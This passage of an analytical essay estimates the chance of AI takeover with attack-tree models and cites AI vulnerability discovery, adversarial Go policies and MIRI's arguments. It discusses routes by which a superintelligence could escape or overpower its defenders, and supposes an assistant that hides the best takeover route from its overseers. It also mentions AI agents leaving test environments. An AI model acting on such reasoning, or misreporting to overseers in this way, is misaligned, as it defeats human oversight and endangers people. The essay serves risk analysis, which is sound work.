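where q is now the chance that a route works if the attacker has got past the bottleneck. However many routes the attacker finds, r can't exceed b. If listed routes have to meet the same condition, the total for the whole tree can't exceed b either.

A bottleneck also makes routes succeed or fail together. In every row of the next table, b × q is 10%, so each route taken alone has a 10% chance of success. The rows differ only in how much of the uncertainty the routes share.

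| b | q | r at λ = 1 | r at λ = 10 | r at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no bottleneck) | 10% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who knows λ and estimates that a typical unlisted route has a 10% chance of success therefore still can't determine r. He also has to specify why routes fail, because extra routes add danger if each fails for its own reasons but add almost nothing if they all fail for the same reason.

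Ordinary computer security has partial bottlenecks. Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* lists several defences that remove no flaws, including sandboxing and detection. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who breaks into it needs further flaws to reach anything valuable. Detection limits how long an intruder can stay. Both can work against flaws that nobody has listed.

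Removing a whole class of flaws usually helps less than adding a bottleneck. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, supposes that half the security-critical flaws in a large program are of one type, and that a new compiler might eliminate them all. If λq were 3, halving the number of routes would lower r from 95% to 78%, while a bottleneck with b = 50% would lower it to 48%.

The value of b depends on the attacker, just as λ and q do. There may be several ways to meet a condition that looks unavoidable, some of them unlisted, in which case the analyst should treat it as an OR node with its own residual branch. A bottleneck that stops four out of five human attackers might stop hardly any superintelligent ones. The formula shows the effect a real bottleneck would have, but not whether a takeover has one.

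### Why attackers end up on unlisted routes

So far q has been the same for every unlisted route, whatever the defenders do. But attackers choose the route most likely to succeed, and defenders can change which route that is. Suppose an attacker gets one attempt and knows a listed route with a 40% chance of success and an unlisted one with 30%. It takes the listed route, but if the defenders halve that route's chance of success to 20%, it switches to the unlisted one. The total risk then falls from 40% to 30%, which is half the reduction the defenders would expect from their tree, and further work on the listed route would not reduce it any more.

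British banks saw a switch of this kind when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud in shops fell while fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose steeply. (Rainer Böhme is not the Böhme who studied fuzzing.) The banks had correctly predicted the fall in losses from lost and stolen cards in Britain, but not how fast criminals would move to the less protected channels, which the banks knew existed.

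Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces 25 threats and knows only roughly how much each would cost to carry out. The attacker knows the exact costs and always takes the cheapest threat still open, if it is profitable. A defender with perfect knowledge does best to block 11 threats at the start, and no attacks follow. At the highest level of uncertainty in the model, a defender who can add defences later does best to start with only 3 and wait for the attacker to reveal the other weak points. Attacks then occur in about a third of the rounds. Waiting is reasonable here because each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. It would be a terrible policy against a takeover, because there would be no later round.

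An attacker that knows what the defenders have checked can also search elsewhere on purpose. *Vulnerabilities and exploits: where are we headed?* (Chauvin, 2026) says that people looking for flaws to exploit concentrate on parts of programs that they know nobody has fuzzed. For open-source software, they can find these parts from published coverage reports. Brown and Cox imagine a more extreme case, in which experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker reads the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may not work, and takes the third. The third attack is then the most likely one, so the ranking is wrong whatever order the experts choose.

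Keeping the tree secret doesn't fully solve this. Brown and Cox return to plans A and B and suppose that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. On the defender's information, B is the obvious choice for the attacker, so all the protection should go there. But if the attacker can find out whether B will work, it will turn to A in the 40% of cases where B won't, even if it never sees the defender's analysis. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 for protecting against both.

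These examples suggest that q may be higher for unlisted routes than for listed ones, because nobody has built defences against the unlisted ones. But q could also be lower, because routes that are hard to think of may be intricate, with more steps that can go wrong. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the target.

### Few routes or many

The value of λ depends on how many routes lie between the analysts' ability and the attacker's. If there are none, r is zero even for an attacker far more capable than the analysts, but an attacker who is only slightly more capable may find dozens of routes if many lie in that range.

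Security specialists have long had a version of this dispute about software. Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair removes a noticeable share of the attacker's options if they are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given flaw. Spring recommends distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, instead of depending on finding every flaw.

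The theorem is weaker support for a large λ than it may appear. It rules out a method that works on all programs, but a particular program may still have few flaws, and people can prove some small programs correct. A flaw may also be too obscure for any attacker to find or too minor to use. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as Chrome, but that the world contains an enormous amount of other code, which changes quickly. If so, λ for a takeover tree could be small for each well-defended target and still large for the world as a whole.

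Anderson's example shows that an attacker weaker than the defender can also find unlisted routes, which the simple model rules out. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug in that time. Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as much testing time, or 10 million hours. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but the rates in the example give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance.

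The difference arises because the analysts in the simple model find everything below their ability, whereas Brian finds a random 1% of a huge supply. Real analysts are probably somewhere in between, so r is above zero even for attackers no better than they are. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, as Anderson then supposes, Paddy's λ falls to about 0.01 a year, and he needs a hundred helpers to get back to one useful bug a year.

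### Defenders who use comparable AI

Defenders can also use AI to look for routes. In the simple model, this raises the analysts' ability and narrows the band. If a stronger tool lets them list 90% of the routes in the band, λ falls to a tenth. At q = 10%, that lowers r from 63% to 10% if λ was 10, but only from almost 100% to 63% if λ was 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model what happens when both sides get better at searching. A program has N flaws. The attacker has enough capacity to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each side's finds are a random selection. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. Their expected number is

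min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where min means the smaller of the two values. This number can serve as λ. The table uses N = 100 and adds the value of r for q = 10%.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 59% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 92% |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 59% |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 63% |

When both sides improve equally, the attacker gains at first, because two small random samples seldom overlap, and the defender gains later, once it has found most of the flaws. A tool that takes both sides from finding 10 flaws to finding 50 makes the defender less safe, while one that takes them from 50 to 99 makes it much safer. The last row shows that even an attacker who can find every flaw can use only those the defender has left.

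This result depends on N being finite and fixed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a defender that repeatedly tests an AI system and repairs what it finds. If there are N possible attacks, each unrepaired attack has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round, and repairs work and last, then the chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

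N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, the defender can be 99% sure of having covered them all after about 1,150 rounds. If the number of attacks keeps growing, the defender may eventually add a repair for each one but never have repairs for all of them at once.

The condition on ε excludes the most worrying case, which is routes that the defenders can't find however long they search. The chance of discovering these routes is zero, so the proof doesn't cover them. More rounds of testing can find only routes within the defenders' ability, so finding the rest requires a better searcher.

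AI may also change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find more similar flaws than people do, which would favour the defender. Chauvin also expects a large overlap if both sides examine the same code with the same AI model. The overlap between people seems to be low. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a model by the bug-bounty specialist Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders shared 9% of bugs in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If an attacker finds 10 flaws, an overlap of 9% leaves about 9 that the defender hasn't found, and r is 60% at q = 10%. With an overlap of 80%, 2 would remain and r would be 18%. But an attacker with a stronger model than the defender's could still find flaws that the weaker model misses.

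Finding a route is also easier than closing it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organisations that invest in defence. It also cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, which would raise N. According to a 2026 post on the blog Shostack + Friends, the discovery of flaws is growing very quickly and their repair much less. Publishing a repair can help attackers for a time. Chauvin notes that they can work out the flaw from the repair and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Closing a route through a government or an economy would probably take longer than repairing a program.

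Against a superintelligence, the defenders would need an assistant of similar ability, and they would have to trust its list of routes. They could check the routes it reported, since following an explanation is often easier than coming up with the idea, but they could not easily check for omitted routes, which may be beyond their own ability to find. An assistant that wanted a takeover to succeed could report many real routes and omit the best one. λ would then fall while r barely changed, since the remaining route would have a high q.

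### Why no data fix λ for a superintelligence

When λq is well below 1, r is roughly b × λ × q, so a tenfold error in any one of these factors causes a tenfold error in r. Once λq is above 3, r is within 5% of b, and further routes hardly change it. An analyst therefore needs to know whether λq is small or large and, if it is large, what b is.

λ is the main obstacle to answering the first part. Someone who puts q anywhere between 1% and 100% is allowing for a factor of 100, but λ could be zero, five or many thousands. If it were 1,000 and there were no bottleneck, q would have to be about 0.01% or less to keep r below 10%.

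It is also unsafe to replace this uncertainty with a single middle value of λ. Suppose an analyst considers λ = 0.1 and λ = 10 equally likely, with q = 10% and no bottleneck. Then r is 1% in the first case and 63% in the second, for an average of 32%. Using λ = 1, halfway between the two values in orders of magnitude, would give 10%.

Analysts can't reliably estimate λ by extending the pattern of routes they have already found, because very different continuations fit the same list equally well. Suppose q = 10% and the list contains 20 easy routes, 10 moderate ones and 5 hard ones. If the number keeps halving at each higher level of difficulty, about 5 more routes exist in total, and r is 39%. If it stays at 5 per level, and the attacker's ability extends ten levels higher, there are 50 more, and r is 99%. If there are no routes above the hardest listed level, r is 0%.

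Even this assumes that difficulty runs along one scale. Some routes that people almost never consider might be easy for an AI system, which might also miss routes that are obvious to people. A superintelligence could then find unlisted routes at every level of difficulty, so counting the hard ones would not show how many it could find in total.

More records of human attacks don't help much, because Good–Turing and similar estimators assume that the next attacker searches like the recorded ones. Brown and Cox argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't base a probability on knowledge that only the attacker has. They were replying to a critic who thought intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know. Their argument fits λ closely, since λ counts exactly the routes that the attacker knows and the analysts don't. Analysts can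 still make a rough guess, but training them to be better calibrated won't supply the missing information.

Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), writes that each new technique for finding software flaws overturns earlier beliefs about how many there are. Improved fuzzers revealed large numbers of flaws in existing programs, and he argues that AI is now doing the same. Chauvin is more optimistic about what remains. His best guess is that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, together with earlier models and techniques, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed, though he accepts that future models' discoveries are hard to estimate. If he is right, λ for a stronger searcher of the same programs is limited to the remaining 20–30%. If each new generation instead finds kinds of flaw that the last one couldn't recognise, his percentage is based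 on too small a total. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by giving the same target to searchers of increasing ability and counting the new flaws each one finds.

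## Evidence on whether stronger searchers find unlisted routes

AI systems now look for vulnerabilities in programs that people have searched for decades, so researchers can see some of what people missed. Experiments with Go programs and evolved circuits provide evidence from other kinds of search. These results affect different parts of an attack tree, so a single count of "new attacks" would hide how they differ.

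### New leaves, new branches and better execution

An attacker can find a new leaf, meaning a specific attack that the tree lacks but whose type it already includes, or a new branch, meaning a type of attack that the tree lacks. It can also carry out listed steps faster, more cheaply or more reliably, in which case the tree has the right structure but the wrong values.

| What the attacker does | Example with the safe | Effect on the tree |
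|---|---|---|
| Finds a new leaf | Tricks the owner's assistant into revealing the combination | Adds an attack under an existing heading |
| Finds a new branch | Freezes the metal with liquid nitrogen and shatters it | Adds a type of attack that no heading covers |
| Executes a listed step better | Picks the lock in a minute instead of an hour | Changes a value but not the shape |

Whether a new attack counts as a leaf or a branch can depend on how the headings are worded. If the safe tree had a heading "force the safe open" instead of "cut the safe open", the liquid nitrogen would be one more leaf under it. One useful test is whether defences against the listed types would also stop the new attack. Steel that is too hard to cut may still shatter when frozen, so by this test the liquid nitrogen is a new branch.

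The distinction determines which figure an analyst should change. In the invented takeover tree, new software flaws justify raising the 2% for the cyber route, or raising r if that 2% covers only known methods. A new branch outside all four headings raises r in either case. Better execution raises the figures for the listed routes, and probably q, the chance that an unlisted route works once the attacker has found it.

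### Old flaws in well-tested software

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe testing Mythos Preview at Anthropic, their employer. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, and asked it in a short prompt to find a vulnerability. They had separate runs focus on different files so that the runs would not all report the same flaw.

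The oldest flaw they report was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, could give an attacker complete control of certain servers. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for decoding video, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical because it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

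All three are new leaves, but they are memory-handling errors, a kind of flaw programmers have known about for decades. The FreeBSD flaw seems to have gone unnoticed mainly because nobody looked closely enough. Carlini and colleagues call it relatively straightforward to explain, and point out that a model can search even the files people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. The FFmpeg flaw was harder to find, since years of fuzzing had missed it. But people could understand both flaws once they were described. The model's advantage may have come partly from searching more, like that of Anderson's defender, who has 10,000 times the attacker's testing time. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

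Memory errors are also unusually easy to confirm, because a testing tool can detect the forbidden access when it happens. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, where the program does something its designers did not intend without accessing forbidden memory. Mythos Preview found many of these too, including ways to bypass a login.

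Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, people had dealt with few of these candidate flaws.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
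| Known to be patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same outside check. In a comparison of severity ratings for 1,868 findings, the firms rated about 76% as high or critical. Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws, so the share of high or critical flaws among all candidates is probably lower.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that maintainers rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Of the findings that both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that somebody had patched 18 real flaws before Anthropic reported them, so the model was not the only one to find them. When he checked Anthropic's public ledger, the company had withdrawn more findings (245) than it listed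 as fixed (202), which made him doubt its rate of confirmed flaws.

The number of candidates rose from 26,153 at Garrity's check, about five months into the project, to 37,966 in November. The increase doesn't show how many flaws remain in any one program, because the total also depends on how many programs the models search.

### How many of the flaws were of a new type

Anthropic assigns each published flaw to a class. Its November list contains 95 public entries from the CVE system, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Of these, 65 (68%) involve reading or writing outside the permitted memory, or using memory after the program has released it. Another 29 have familiar labels, such as faulty certificate checks and database injection. The last is labelled "other", but its title describes an ordinary memory error. None of the 95 is evidently a new branch of an attack tree.

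The share of memory errors is high partly because Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. They did so because critical software is prone to these errors, the easy ones are already gone, and their team could verify the rest quickly. The labels are also broad, so an unusual attack could fit under a familiar label.

Even without these problems, a sample of 95 could miss a rare type. If 3% of the flaws were of a new type, the chance that a random sample contained none would be

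0.97⁹⁵ = 0.06, or 6%.

Three percent of the 6,009 confirmed flaws would be about 180. The public entries aren't a random sample, because Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic says these organisations found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without publishing enough detail.

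Public records provide a partial check on these claims. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm per month. They also disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer to repair the flaws they disclosed. The excluded firms could use other AI models, so the result concerns access to Mythos Preview, not AI in general. But Anthropic chose the participants, and a firm with a new security programme might have published more flaws for other reasons.

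His data also show that human searchers moved to software that the model had not reached. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. Attackers could do the same, as Brown and Cox's attackers do when they learn what the defenders have checked.

### A heavily searched program

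curl is a program for transferring data over networks, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes what happened when Mythos Preview examined its code after years of human review and fuzzing. Three other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred repairs in 8 to 10 months, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

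Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of curl's code. curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few mistakes. Stenberg found no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools, and wrote that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find as his team fixed the easier ones.

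He also notes that AI tools use methods that conventional code analysers lack, such as checking code against its own comments or the rules of a network protocol. But every flaw they had reported in curl was a new instance of a known kind of error. A new search method can therefore add leaves to an attack tree without adding branches.

The result fits the view that flaws become sparse in small, well-defined programs that many people inspect. But it is one scan of one program, and Stenberg received more reports of suspected flaws while he was writing and expected AI tools to keep finding them. The report on curl also can't show what a stronger model would find, because nobody knows how many flaws Mythos Preview missed.

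### Known steps on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test whether models can carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mosk cites AISI's results, in which Mythos Preview completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

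These results measure how well the model carries out an attack. AISI knew which steps to look for and counted how many the model completed, so a high score doesn't require a new type of attack. The networks also had no active defenders to detect or block the intruder.

Better execution can still matter a great deal in a long attack. An attack with 32 required steps is an AND node with 32 children. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing all of them would require a 96.3% chance of success at each:

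0.963³² ≈ 0.30.

The attacker would need a 98.4% success rate at each step to raise its overall chance of success to 60%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double that chance. With only ten attempts per version, though, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could also be luck.

AISI's tests of individual skills show a similar improvement. No model could solve expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Carlini and colleagues also tested how well models could turn flaws that had already been found into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. In another test, Mythos Preview chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones in the Linux operating system and wrote working attacks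 for more than half of the 40.

Some of its attacks on Linux combined two, three or four flaws, none of which was enough alone. If an analyst had listed each flaw and dismissed it as harmless, the combination would be an unlisted route made from known parts. That route would still not be a new branch, because fixing any one of the flaws it needs would block it.

The Linux results are also evidence of a shared bottleneck. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws that attackers could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's several layers of defence. Many new leaves therefore added little to the attacker's chance of success. The successful attacks started from an ordinary user's account. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make attacks tedious to become much weaker, since models can get through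 tedious work quickly, but they expect defences that impose hard barriers to last better.

### A circuit that worked as a radio

A search can find a new branch without much intelligence if it can use features of the world that its designers left out. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical signal. The algorithm set the switches connecting transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output, and kept and varied the arrangements that scored well.

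One circuit produced a suitable signal by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. Bird and Layzell had not planned for any signal to enter from outside, but they scored the output regardless of its source. A simulation of only the transistors and switches would have had no radio waves for the circuit to use.

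This is the clearest new branch among these results. It resembles the cooled memory attack because the route existed in the physical system but not in the designers' model of it. But the algorithm faced no opponent and could try one arrangement after another with immediate feedback. The circuit it found could also produce its signal only with computers nearby.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which AI agents left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These incidents show that testers can be wrong about the boundaries of their own environments.

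### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, researchers can study attacks under fixed rules against a defender far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary through repeated play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's internal values.

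Their first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this method and repeated the training. The new adversary found a different weakness. KataGo could form a large ring of stones and fail to detect that the adversary was about to capture all of them.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether defenders could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to its practice games since December 2022. The resulting program defended well against the original ring attack but lost to adversaries trained against the new version. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier adversary but was still vulnerable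 to new ones.

In the table, "search" is roughly the number of possible positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096, KataGo already plays much better than the best human players.

| Version of KataGo | Search | Adversary's method | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Early pass | 99.9% |
| Protected against early passes | 4,096 | Ring | 95.7% |
| Original | 10 million | Ring | 72% |
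| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | New version of the ring | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% |
| May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | New version of the ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | New version of the ring | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | Another version of the ring | 81% |

More search helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Training also increased the computing power needed to find new attacks, but the last adversary in the table still needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training its opponent. Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring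 attacks beat that program too.

If analysts had drawn a tree of KataGo's weaknesses from its ordinary games, the early pass, the ring and the gift would each have been a new branch, and the later ring attacks would have been new leaves of the ring branch. KataGo's developer made the same distinction in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, noting that ring positions can differ in size, shape and the stones inside them. He expected each adversary to settle on one or two weaknesses and leave many others undiscovered. People playing Go online also found new ring positions once they knew what to look for.

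He suggested that KataGo missed the ring attacks because such positions rarely arise when it trains against itself. The gift attack depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position. The rule almost never changes the best move, and KataGo's network appeared not to account for it in these positions. Both explanations suggest that a defender can be far stronger than people on average and still have gaps in situations it seldom meets.

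The attackers were not stronger players than KataGo. Amateurs could beat Wang and colleagues' adversaries, which had learned only how to exploit one opponent. The attackers' advantage was extensive practice against a fixed copy of KataGo. The results are therefore strong evidence that a specialised search can find new branches, but weaker evidence that attackers with greater general ability find more of them.

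### Methods that attackers use in practice

In recorded breaches, attackers use familiar methods far more often than new branches of the attack tree. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covered more than 12,000 breaches, found that attackers first got in by misusing credentials such as passwords in 22% of cases and by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 20%. Many of those vulnerabilities are not new leaves either. Carlini and colleagues note that much of the harm comes from publicly known flaws for which a patch exists but has not been installed.

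Attackers also exploit few of the flaws defenders publish. Before Project Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participating firms' disclosed flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk estimates that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. In his comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change.

Mosk reports that the chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. The exploited share would halve if disclosures doubled and the number of exploited flaws stayed the same, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that attackers lost any of the flaws they were using. It does suggest that they had not found most of the additional flaws before the firms disclosed them.

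These figures describe the routes attackers chose, which may differ from those they could have found. An attacker who already has an easy way in has no reason to look for a new one, so using it is little evidence of their ability to find others. Investigators may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar method.

### From programs to whole societies

No study has measured what a system far above human level would find if it searched the defences of a whole society. Mythos Preview searched programs that researchers could copy, run thousands of times and test for errors automatically. Nobody can do that with a government or an economy, so new routes through them may be harder to find. But far fewer people have searched governments and economies for weaknesses the way they have searched curl, so more unlisted routes may remain.

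The software figures are also biased towards flaws that people can understand, because outside reviewers would probably not confirm a flaw if they could not reproduce it or follow the model's explanation. Automatic tests can confirm a memory error even if nobody understands how the model found it, but nobody has such a test for a new type of attack on an institution. A superintelligence's most unusual routes could therefore be the least likely to appear in the evidence, even if it reported them honestly.

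## The argument that unlisted routes dominate for a superintelligence

Nobody can watch a superintelligence search a society for weaknesses, so people who expect it to win by unlisted routes have to argue from more general premises. Their argument has four:

1. Any tree of takeover routes omits some routes.
2. Some of the omitted routes would work.
3. A superintelligence would find at least one that works.
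4. It could carry that route out before anyone stopped it.

If all four are true, r is close to 100%, far above the few per cent that an analyst might get from the listed routes.

The premises are reconstructed from several works by people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus's review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), reports that they expect humanity to lose a conflict with a superintelligence, partly because it could discover strategies that no human can currently anticipate. MIRI's *The Problem* claims that people could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack and "still not have scratched the surface", and that a superintelligence could attempt many takeovers at once and would need only one to work.

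Soares also made a related argument that is easy to confuse with this one. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with a broad range of human-level abilities.) By "disjunctive" he means that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and failure at any one could be fatal. For example, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and organisations must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. These are conditions for building a safe AI, and he doesn't count the ways a dangerous one could win.

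One commenter objected that Soares treats the AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is far below what is possible. He argued that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and that Go programs went from their first win against a professional to never losing to one in about a year. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states the missing premise that, without breakthroughs in safety or global coordination, developers will scale up early systems until those systems can kill all humans.

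### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People may have good reason to expect a win even if they can't name the winning route. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Nobody could predict all its moves without playing at least as well as it does, but it is easy to predict that it will beat a human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People become less sure what a program will do, but more sure of the outcome, as it becomes more capable.

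The prediction about Stockfish depends on knowing that it selects moves that lead to a win, not just on its moves being hard to predict. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that an opponent choosing at random among reasonable-looking moves would also be hard to predict, but nobody would expect those moves to turn out surprisingly good.

This answers critics who won't take a takeover seriously until somebody describes exactly how it would happen. But the prediction about Stockfish also relies on chess programs having beaten strong players many times and on both sides starting with the same pieces. No AI system has ever taken over, and one that tried would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents. Even a very strong chess program can lose to an amateur if it starts without its queen.

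People also know that a player can lose a game of chess. But a superintelligence could never beat someone who plays tic-tac-toe correctly, because, as *What is Vinge's principle?* notes, no undiscovered winning strategy exists. The page calls a domain "rich" if it has too many strategies for people to find the best ones, or if people can't set absolute limits on what is achievable in it, as in geopolitics. A takeover is therefore unlike tic-tac-toe, but being unable to prove that a takeover is impossible doesn't show that it is possible.

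If W is the event that the AI system has a winning strategy from where it starts, then

P(takeover) = P(W) × P(takeover | W).

The comparison with Stockfish is a reason to set the second factor high. Someone who thinks W is 50% likely can fully accept the comparison and still put the chance of a takeover at no more than 50%.

Chess is also a poor example of an unlisted route. A beginner can list every legal move, including the one Stockfish will play, but can't tell how good it is, so the winning move is like a listed route with too low a value. A superintelligence might also win by a route that was listed but underrated. In the fictional takeover that Kraus describes from the book, the AI steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, and analysts have discussed both dangers for years. If a superintelligence had a 90% chance of success by the four listed routes in the invented takeover tree,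 the total risk would be at least 90% even if r were zero.

The best reason to expect unlisted routes is that an attacker in the real world, unlike a chess program, isn't limited to a known set of moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

### A case built on listed routes

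There can be many routes to catastrophe without any of them being unlisted. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, describes paths of the form "A or B or C". He worries that focusing on one story, in which a system becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, makes people miss others. That focus also invites the fair criticism that such a specific story is unlikely.

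Sotala lists alternatives at several stages. An AI system might become dangerous through a rapid gain in general ability, through a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, or through one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might escape, or its owners might release it because of competitive pressure or because they trust it. It might also officially have only an advisory role but give advice that nobody dares to ignore. These stages form an AND node whose children are OR nodes, since the system needs both a dangerous capability and enough freedom to use it.

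The list of crucial capabilities ends with "something else", which is in effect a residual branch. Removing that entry would barely weaken Sotala's case, which depends mainly on the named alternatives. But MIRI's claim about a hundred foreseen attacks would still hold if all hundred were hopeless.

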